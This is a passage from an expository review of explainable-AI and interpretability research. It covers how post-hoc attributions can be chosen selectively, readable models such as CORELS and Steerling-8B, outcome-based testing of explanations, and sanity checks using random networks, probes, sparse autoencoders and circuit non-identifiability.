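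The bank can choose among several defensible explanations, so it doesn't need to lie. In the earlier example, it gives 5 penalty points for a late payment and 5 for a high debt ratio. An applicant with both problems got the attribution (5,5) because the reference applicant had neither. If the bank instead uses a reference applicant with high debt but no late payment, the same method gives (5,0), and the explanation no longer attributes any of the penalty to debt. With a reference applicant who has a late payment but low debt, it gives (0,5). All three attributions apply the SHAP formula correctly.

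The bank can also choose the explanation method and its settings. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one person's result from one model, and the methods did not all rank the same input as most important. On a standard set of German credit data with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models gave the same prediction for 94% of the test cases, yet SHAP's explanations of a shared prediction could differ considerably between them. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. Researchers have also shown that a developer can build a model to mislead explanation tools.

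These experiments show how much freedom a bank would have, but not whether real banks use it. A regulator could remove some of that freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference data, although the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues make the stronger claim that a complicated model has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. This is persuasive when applied to dividing credit among inputs, since every division depends on a rule that someone chose. But some of an applicant's questions do have one answer for any given model, such as whether they would have got the loan with a lower debt ratio and everything else unchanged.

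An examiner needs to be able to run the model to check even that answer. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly.

### Persuasion as good design

Liu, Su and Lease (2025) do not regard persuasion as a problem. In *Rhetorical XAI*, they argue that an explanation should show how AI works and also "why AI merits use". They borrow three kinds of appeal from Aristotle. Logos is the appeal to reasoning, for instance through a chart that presents a model's logic in terms people can follow. Ethos is the appeal to credibility, which depends on who gives the explanation and whether they are a suitable source for the decision at hand. Pathos is the appeal to emotion, which connects the explanation to what users hope for or need.

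Their best argument is that no explanation is neutral. Somebody has to choose its wording, layout and source, and these choices affect whether people believe it. They may reject a true explanation because they distrust its source. It is better to study these effects than to ignore them. Herman could accept this, since her two-stage method also has a step for adapting an explanation to its audience. But she wants to measure how much fidelity is lost in the adaptation, while Liu and colleagues add a second goal, adoption, which an explanation can achieve without being faithful.

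That second goal again raises the problem of opposed interests. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system needs to know why it might be worth using, but a refused applicant has no such choice to make, and an explanation that also promotes the bank's system serves the bank. Liu and colleagues recognise that designers can use the same techniques for "dark patterns", interfaces that deceive users for someone else's benefit. Their paper is a narrative review of existing designs, so it does not establish that emotional appeals help people trust a system only when it deserves trust.

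### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Replacing the opaque model would avoid many of these problems, if a readable one could do the same job. Rudin says that for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of late payments, it usually can. Her example for rearrest comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. It chooses the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

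With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. For Broward County it produced this model:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

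Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can also see what the rules leave out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS omits this too, and Rudin suspects many judges do not know that. Rudin and colleagues point out that people can criticise the three rules because they can read them, but do not recommend that courts adopt the rules.

Credit scoring is a second example. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable additive model, found no difference in accuracy between it and opaque models on the competition data, and won a prize.

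Rudin suggests this might happen often because of the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. She conjectures that when the set contains many different models, at least one of them is probably simple. Even if she is right, a simple model may be hard to find. A large Rashomon set would also let a bank choose, from many accurate scorecards, the one whose reasons are least embarrassing. But the bank would then have to use that scorecard, so the reasons it gave would be its real ones. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate for this kind of reason, though they knew of no research on readable models used by someone with opposed interests.

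Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations, which they call "insincere-by-design" because a separate algorithm supplies the reasons after the decision. But they think readable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine for example, and that lawmakers should face this trade-off openly. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model for an important decision to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. This would help to establish, case by case, whether a readable model would be less accurate.

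### Readable models can also mislead

A person who can follow a model's arithmetic can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Someone might conclude from the first CORELS rule that youth makes men commit crimes. The rule shows only that young men in these data were often arrested, and an arrest is not proof of a crime. Rudin warns that an input can be important in a purely predictive model without causing the outcome. People can make the same mistake with the weights in a simple sum, such as the weight on vaccination in Lipton's model of flu risk.

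A simpler model can also be less readable. Adjusting a survey for respondents' education makes a pollster's model more complicated but its result easier to defend, because people with degrees may be more likely to answer. Rudin's definition allows for this, since she holds that what counts as interpretable depends on the field.

Size is a harder limit on readable models. Jessica Hullman, a researcher who writes about statistical communication, described a 2023 talk on additive models by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors. These models are easy to read when each input contributes separately, as in a scorecard, but become harder to read as they add terms for combinations of inputs. Twenty inputs have 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. Images and text have far more inputs, and a single pixel or word fragment often means little by itself.

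For images, Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network uses these comparisons to calculate the label, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from.

### A language model with readable parts

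In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs applied a similar idea to language in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters (the settings it learns). They first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label text with them. They then placed a concept module just before the final step, in which the model scores each word it could produce.

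That final step is simple enough to make an exact breakdown possible. The score for a word y is h·W_y, where h is a list of numbers that represents the text so far and W_y is a list of weights for that word. The module writes h as a sum of parts, one for each concept plus a remainder r:

h = h₁ + h₂ + … + r, so h·W_y = h₁·W_y + h₂·W_y + … + r·W_y

Each concept's contribution to the score is therefore part of the calculation, and no second tool has to estimate it. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

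Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on another 150 billion that included more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the amount of computation differed, this comparison cannot show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test by training a series of smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The module takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the team calculates that this would fall below 1% in the largest models.

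These results count against the assumption that readable structure must reduce performance more as language models grow, at least up to this size. But Steerling-8B is not readable in the way a scorecard is, because an ordinary, opaque network still decides which concepts apply to a text. The exact breakdown covers only what happens after that. If the module showed that the concept "debt" had raised the score of the word "refuse", a user could suppress the concept to confirm the effect, but could not see from the breakdown why the network had detected debt.

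## The case for testing outcomes instead of asking for explanations

Some researchers question the assumption, shared by defenders of post-hoc explanations and advocates of readable models, that people need to know how a model works. They think people usually want something else, such as accurate predictions, fair decisions or someone to hold responsible, and that it is better to check for those directly. The sociologist Duncan Watts made this argument about his own field and then extended it to automated decisions.

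### Two meanings of "explanation"

Watts (2014), in *Common sense and sociological explanations*, argues that social scientists use "explanation" to mean two different things. A causal explanation describes how an outcome would have differed if its supposed cause had been different. It therefore makes predictions, and researchers can judge it by their accuracy. The other kind of explanation makes a known outcome understandable, usually by describing what the people involved wanted and believed, and people judge it by its plausibility. Watts objects that sociologists often accept an explanation because it makes sense and then treat it as causal.

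He traces the habit to everyday life, where we anticipate other people by imagining ourselves in their position. This works well enough with familiar people, partly because we soon find out when we are wrong, but less well for large or distant events. When we imagine a situation, we leave out details that turn out to matter, such as the German music that led shoppers in one experiment to buy more German wine. Imagination also misleads us about groups. In a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each member of a crowd joins a riot once a certain number of others, the person's threshold, have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, each rioter sets off the next and everyone riots. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only one person riots. Anyone who explained these outcomes by the mood of the crowd would describe two almost identical crowds as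 very different.

In a later reply to critics, Watts imagines explaining the success of the Beatles. A statistical model of every band's sales might account for 30 to 40% of the variation, with the best predictor being a single star, which the Beatles did not have. A historian could tell a far more satisfying story about baby boomers coming of age and a country grieving for President Kennedy. But nobody can observe the same years without those factors to check whether they made the difference.

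Watts proposes building an explanation from some cases, then checking whether it correctly predicts a similar case that was not used to build it. The new case can be in the past, and the prediction can be a probability. Passing this test does not prove causation, since the type of school people attended may predict their income only because of who goes to which school. Watts therefore recommends experiments where they are possible. Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, defended imagining oneself in other people's positions. Watts replied that this is an indispensable source of hypotheses, and that he objects only to using it to decide which ones are true.

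In his slides for a talk, *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, Watts applies the same reasoning to automated decisions. He sees nothing wrong with enjoying understanding for its own sake, but thinks it is a mistake to treat understandability as a sign of causation or of generalization to new cases, when it would be "better to test for them directly". He says the same of accountability. A bank is accountable if it has to reverse and compensate for wrongful refusals, even if nobody can follow its model. Explaining its refusals is not enough if it never corrects one. He does not say in the slides how to test for accountability, which is harder than checking a prediction.

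### Testing for fairness and for medical benefit

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people often want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. If they insist on interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and may overlook others. An account of how a network works might not even justify its decisions. Krishnan compares it to a person who, when asked the reason for an answer, describes how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri 2021, a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*). Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

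*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that reading a model that leaves out sensitive inputs shows exactly how it uses the others, but not whether its predictions are fair. A scorecard without ethnicity could still refuse more good borrowers from one ethnic group than from another. To find out, someone has to compare the groups' results. This is difficult because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of them, which would cost money but give a direct answer.

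Supporters of outcome testing in medicine often start with the example of drugs. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They argue that trust in drugs depends on clinical trials and on regulators who protect patients. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends reasoning from mechanisms, acknowledges the force of this argument with an invented case. A readable model uses five measurements and detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests in intensive care. An opaque model uses hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can fully interpret and detects 85%, so it would warn staff about 100 more of every 1,000 patients about to have an arrest. The paper first responds that developers have often invested too little in improving the readable model.

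Even so, a higher detection rate may not mean more survivors. The opaque model might raise more false alarms, or staff might hesitate over a warning they cannot interpret. A trial that randomly assigned hospital wards to one model or the other and counted deaths would account for both possibilities. But the result might not hold at a hospital with different patients. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it could undermine either how well a model works in new settings or how well clinicians make decisions with it.

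### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by a decision should receive a justification. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he suspects he has an infection and knows the blood service will test for it. This explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. Post-hoc tools are meant to reveal the motivating reason for a model's decision, but Babic and colleagues think they fail to do so. People can give normative reasons without looking inside the model. Similarly, American appeal judges assess a trial judge's stated reasons without asking what actually moved the judge.

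Suppose an algorithm places Tom, a black patient, low in the queue for a kidney. To justify this, someone would have to compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his likely benefit with those of other patients, and respect principles such as ignoring race. Now suppose the queue has 50 white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, followed by 50 black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health, with Tom in position 57. This order would be hard to justify, and anyone can see that from the queue without inspecting the algorithm.

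A sound justification can still hide the real reason for a decision. A bank could truthfully say that an applicant's high debt justifies a refusal, even if its model had approved people with the same debt from another ethnic group. Babic and colleagues accept that a trial judge's motives matter if the judge took a bribe, and discrimination seems to be a similar exception. They would also examine the overall pattern of decisions, which could reveal the unequal treatment if someone had the data to compare the groups.

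### Measuring what an explanation adds

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply outcome testing to explanations themselves, by measuring how much an explanation improves decisions. The researcher first has to specify a decision problem, which consists of:

- the available actions, such as approving or refusing a loan
- the possible states of the world, such as whether the applicant will repay
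- a score for each combination of action and state
- the probabilities that connect those states with the information the user has.

Guo and colleagues then imagine a perfectly rational user who knows all these probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Let R(V) be this user's average score with information V, and R(∅) the score with no information about individual cases. If X stands for the input features and H for the decisions people make without the explanation, the three measures are:

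1. **Theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅).** This is the most that a rational user could gain from information about individual cases. It depends on the decision problem and not on the explanation.
2. **Human-complementary value, R(X) − R(H).** This is the part of the possible gain that people's own decisions do not already capture.
3. **Behavioural value.** This is the average score of people who receive the explanation minus the average score of people who do not, ideally measured in a randomised experiment.

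Here is an example with invented numbers for 400 loan applicants.

| Applicant's problems | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 10 |
| Late payment only | 60 | 40 |
| High debt only | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 90 |

A decision scores 1 if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default, and 0 otherwise. A rational loan officer who knew only the totals would approve everyone and be right 250 times. An officer who also saw each applicant's inputs would refuse only those with both problems and be right 330 times. The theoretic value is the difference, 80/400, or 0.20.

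A real officer might see the model's recommendations but still refuse everyone with a late payment. This officer is right 310 times. A rational user who saw only those decisions could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 20/400, or 0.05. The bank then adds attributions, which show no penalty for a late payment without high debt, and the officer starts approving half of the applicants in that group. If that half is typical of the group, the officer makes 10 more correct decisions. The behavioural value is 10/400, or 0.025, which is half of the available gain.

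The perfectly rational officer would gain nothing from the attributions. The tool computes its explanation z from the inputs x and the prediction ŷ, so z contains no information about the state s that x and ŷ do not:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The probabilities stay the same, so the best action does too. If x includes everything the model uses, the prediction is redundant for the same reason. In the example, the rational officer already knows that 60% of applicants with only a late payment repay.

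Real users do not know all the probabilities and do not always act well on what they know. Guo and colleagues suggest that an explanation could help someone who takes in the inputs imperfectly, if it is easier to read than the inputs. It could also help someone who has the right information but chooses badly, by letting them compare the explanation with their own knowledge to judge whether the prediction is correct. Someone with no relevant knowledge could not make that comparison and would need more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

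Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have come from what the highlights revealed about the model. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of them added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so the framework would have predicted this result.

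In a third test, the task was to use a sparse autoencoder's features to tell whether a language model had learned from toxic comments. Showing the five most important features raised accuracy by 4 points, but it remained far below the benchmark. Another language model took the place of the human judges, so this is weak evidence about people. The benchmark is only an estimate when the inputs are complex. If every text or X-ray in the data is unique, a user who knew the outcome for each would appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the estimate then depends on the grouping.

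### What outcome tests can miss

Someone has to think of a test before running it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that measures of bias cover only known attributes, so they can miss biases that nobody anticipated. Babic and colleagues imagine a clear and otherwise fair rule for allocating organs that penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a rule need not produce trust, but it also illustrates this limit of testing. Anyone reading the rule would notice the fault at once, but a tester would have to think of comparing patients by their cars.

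Accuracy tests can also miss such faults. They missed the classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", and LIME's explanation helped identify what to check. Watts could accept this, since he values explanations for exploring systems and refining questions. But such missed faults are a reason to use explanations when designing tests, rather than treat the two as alternatives.

Testers can also measure the wrong outcome. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) agree that some systems need no explanation, either because errors have no significant consequences or because people have studied the system thoroughly in use. Like Lipton, they think explanation is needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. The invented loan example is incomplete because it treats a bad loan and a missed good one as equally costly. If a default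 costs the bank more than 1.5 times what it earns from a repaid loan, lending to applicants with only a late payment loses money. In that case, the officer was right to refuse them, and the attributions made the decisions worse.

Guo and colleagues can allow for uncertainty about how to weigh outcomes by calculating an explanation's value under many scoring rules and taking the lowest result. That does not help if the decision problem leaves out a goal. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a reader imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If she learned that this was because the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified.

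Outcome tests usually describe groups, but a person who contests a decision is asking about one case. A bank's model could pass every test of accuracy and fairness and still reject an applicant because a clerk mistyped their records. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that accountability differs from providing information because it lets people question the logic behind a decision. Babic and colleagues say that people may be owed a justification because it gives others something to challenge and shows respect for the person harmed, though they warn that it can also placate that person. But a justification based on a mistyped record will look sound to anyone who doesn't know about the error. The applicant needs to be told which data the model used, as EU law already requires, and whether correct data would have changed the decision. The bank can check the latter by correcting the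 record and rerunning the model.

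## Does the explanation depend on the model it explains?

If an explanation describes how a model works, destroying the model should change the explanation. A scorecard meets this requirement automatically because its points are also its explanation, so changing one changes the other. A post-hoc tool might not, because its output could come mostly from the applicant's data or the tool's own design and still look convincing. Researchers check for this by running the tool on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism that the tool claims to find. The usual choice is a network with the same structure as the real one but random weights (the settings that training normally adjusts). This network has learned nothing, so any learned reasoning the tool seems to find in it must have another source.

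### Heat maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They tested tools that produce heat maps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind of heat map shows the gradient, which is how much the score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly.

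Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". In the model test, they took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block at a time, from the output back towards the input. After each of the 17 steps, they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals. In the data test, they shuffled the labels of a training set, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. On new pictures, this network did no better than guessing, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

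The plain gradient and GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. It traces the gradient back through the network but discards negative values on the way. This gives crisp maps, but they barely changed as the network's learned weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues had called the method completely insensitive to the weights, but they later posted a correction with their code because randomising the lowest layers does distort its maps. Even so, the map from a fully random network looks very much like the input picture.

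Two other methods gave a mixed result. One multiplies the gradient by the picture, and the other, integrated gradients, does the same after averaging the gradient over a series of faded copies. The outline of a bird remained visible in both maps after several blocks had become random, because you can still see a picture after multiplying it by random numbers. However, the signs of the values had become meaningless, so a pixel that had counted in favour of "bird" might now count against it. The new maps still correlated with the old ones when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they included them, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

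Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Someone who sees a bird's outline light up may conclude that the network relied on the bird, when the method has only traced the outlines in the photograph. This supports part of Herman's hypothesis about persuasive explanations, because it shows that a method's output can look right to people for reasons that have little to do with the model.

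### Objections to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the model test depends on the task. In an ordinary photograph, the trained network may use the outlines, so a method that highlights them could be right. To remove this ambiguity, the researchers made pictures containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so a faithful map should highlight a different object for each network. Maps from the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both did this, and they also differed visibly from the maps of a random network. The paper concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

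These results are compatible with the original ones, because Guided Backpropagation's output can depend on which object a network uses and still reflect little of what the network's upper layers have learned. An engineer could trust it to show which object the network uses, but not what those layers have learned.

Adebayo and colleagues note that the structure of an image network affects how it processes pictures even before training, and they show that gradient maps of a single untrained layer already pick out edges. A map that changes little when the network's weights are randomised might therefore reflect the network's structure, but it could not help an engineer find a fault that the network had learned from its data.

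Passing the test proves less than failing it. A program that scrambled the picture using the network's weights as a key would produce a different map for every network without explaining any of them. A tool that responds to the model may also fail to distinguish between two models. SHAP, for example, queries the model directly but gives (5,5) for both of the banks whose penalty formulas differ.

### A dead salmon and a random language model

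In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional content. The analysis separately tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the brain scan. If a test gives a false alarm 1% of the time, 10,000 tests will give about 100 false alarms. The researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for this to show what happens without it.

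Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem, with deeper causes. They set all the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, at random. They then ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in those activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. The probe predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about films or language.

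The comparison with the salmon is only partly right, because a random language model does hold information about its input, while the salmon's brain held none about the photographs. The model still assigns every word its own fixed list of numbers, so a probe may be able to detect that a sentence contains "terrible". That would show that the activations contain clues about sentiment, but not that the network had learned to recognise it.

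Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the years from 2016 to 2019, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), as a period in which researchers used probes to build up a large catalogue of information present in networks. How much of that catalogue reflects learning is hard to know without a comparison. Méloux and colleagues propose running the same probe on many random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

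With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. They tried this on three tasks.

- **Sentiment.** Using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None of the layers did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer to doing so.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes had to tell nouns from verbs and so on. Only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks.
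- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in a small model, Pythia-160m. Here the null models kept the trained word embeddings (the numbers assigned to each word before any further processing) and randomised the rest. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did much better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations.

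The third result survived the test, but it is smaller than it would have looked in a comparison with random guessing. The choice of null model matters here because the embeddings are themselves trained, so this comparison measures only what the later layers add to them. Similarly, much of the grammatical information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so the result for parts of speech does not mean that the other layers lack it.

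### Four ways to go wrong

In a revised version of the paper, Méloux and colleagues distinguish four problems.

1. **Estimation error.** The method has too little data, so another sample would give a different explanation. SHAP has this problem when it tries only some of the possible sets of inputs.
2. **Misspecification.** No explanation of the permitted form fits the model well. A weighted sum cannot reproduce the first bank's formula, which penalises only the combination of late payments and debt.
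3. **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals.
4. **A measure that does not match the claim.** The researcher measures one thing and reports another. For example, Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can extract information which a network holds but does not use, so a successful probe cannot establish that the information affects the output.

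More data fixes the first problem, but more data of the same kind doesn't help with the other three. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the common cause of most failures in the field, but the evidence from sentiment probes and sparse autoencoders seems to better fit the fourth problem, in which a correct measurement supports the wrong conclusion.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

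A sparse autoencoder usually breaks a network's activations into tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model describe each one and then score the description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a scoring method in which a language model reads the description and a set of passages with some words marked, then judges which passages mark the words that really activate the feature. A good score means the description predicts when the feature is active.

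Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several randomised versions, one of which kept the trained word embeddings. They also made a control in which a word received new random numbers every time it appeared, so the network got no consistent information about the text. They scored 100 randomly chosen features for each autoencoder.

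In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored better. The control's result suggests that the apparent meaning comes from the text itself. Most words are rare, so text already has the kind of structure that a sparse autoencoder looks for, and random layers may preserve or even sharpen it. A feature active only on the word "serendipitous" would get a good description and a high score, even in a network that had learned nothing.

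Heap and colleagues then measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, most features responded to only one or a few words at every depth. So the autoencoders found a difference in trained models that the standard score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues say their result does not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features. But it does mean that a high score cannot replace an intervention such as the one in the Sieve project, where changing the features changed what the model wrote.

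### Shuffled properties

Psychologists have collected lists of the properties that people associate with words, such as that a dog has fur. Researchers had trained small models to predict these properties from BERT's word embeddings, and took accurate predictions as evidence that the embeddings contain the corresponding knowledge. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) scrambled the properties instead of the model, repeating the procedure with the real properties, with properties reassigned at random, and with pure noise.

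| List of properties | Real | Reassigned | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The first two rows measure how well the top ten predictions match the list, and the third is a rank correlation. In every row, 0 means no success and 1 means a perfect score.

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' own figures, the reassigned properties never reach half the score of the real ones, although they write that the reassigned properties scored nearly as well. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that a substantial part of the score comes from the shape of the list and not from its meaning. They also found that predicting the McRae list from itself scores only 0.27, so the embeddings' 0.25 is close to the maximum.

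In another test, they replaced the correct category of each word with a random one, so that a dog might become a kind of vehicle. The score on the McRae list fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method ignores meaning, but they left all the other properties intact, so a large drop was unlikely in any case.

The same paper examines maps of a language model's attention weights. The maps still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the words' embeddings or added noise. This resembles the result for image heat maps, but the researchers report no measure of how structured the maps looked.

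### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Intervening on a network's internal parts should give stronger evidence than probes or scores, because it tests whether a part affects the output. But even a perfect result may not single out one explanation, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed with networks small enough to check every possibility.

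Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. These methods all give the same outputs, so finding out which one the network uses requires looking inside it.

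Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. The first was to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what its neurons do. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, they could assign logical steps to a circuit's neurons in about 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activity, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

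The second strategy, called causal abstraction, starts with a candidate method and looks for places in the network that could carry out its steps. To test a place, the researcher runs the network on one input, copies the activity there into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the candidate method predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate methods, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

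These totals count the same method in two different places as two explanations, so there are fewer methods than explanations to choose from. But the two candidate methods passed equally well, so the question of which method the network uses had no single answer either.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

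All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, where nobody can list every circuit. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scale, but think anyone who expects this should show why. In their paper on dead salmons, they add that the small networks had incompatible explanations even when their weights were random. They also cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. Part of the danger comes from how the researcher translates the network's activity into the steps of the candidate method. If the translation can be complicated enough, it may perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

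### Why rival explanations fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues trace non-identifiability to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that there is too little evidence to distinguish between explanations that describe different mechanisms. Suppose an engineer has a sample of a bank's decisions in which the applicants with late payments are the same ones who have high debt ratios. "The bank refuses late payers" and "the bank refuses people with high debt" then fit equally well. To distinguish between them, the engineer can run the model on an invented applicant who has only one of these problems. Without such evidence, researchers can allow only certain explanations, such as simple ones, but this adds an assumption that may be false.

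Overdetermination is a fact about the model itself, which has several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the same output. Suppose the bank's software runs two identical checks for late payments, A and B, and refuses an applicant if either check finds one. If x is 1 for an applicant with a late payment and 0 otherwise, then

A = x, B = x, refusal = A or B

If the engineer deletes B, every decision stays the same, so A alone is a perfect circuit. By the same reasoning, B alone is too, and so are both together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no general preference for simplicity can break the tie because the two checks are interchangeable. An engineer who reported that "check A causes the refusals" might delete A and find that nothing changed. McGrath and colleagues observed something similar in language models, where removing a part that seemed important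 had little effect because other parts compensated. They called this the hydra effect.

A different intervention solves this small case. The engineer forces A to report a late payment for an applicant who has none, and the bank refuses. The explanation "B alone" predicts an approval, so it is wrong. Forcing B in the same way rules out "A alone", which leaves only the explanation that includes both checks. But in a large network, some mechanisms may back each other up only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

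### Why attribution methods disagree

Bordt and colleagues found that attribution methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. Sometimes they disagree because they calculate different things. At the first bank, LIME with a narrow width gives the amount that removing each problem would save (10 and 10), while SHAP divides the total between the problems (5 and 5). Both are right, but a user who sees only the numbers cannot tell what they represent.

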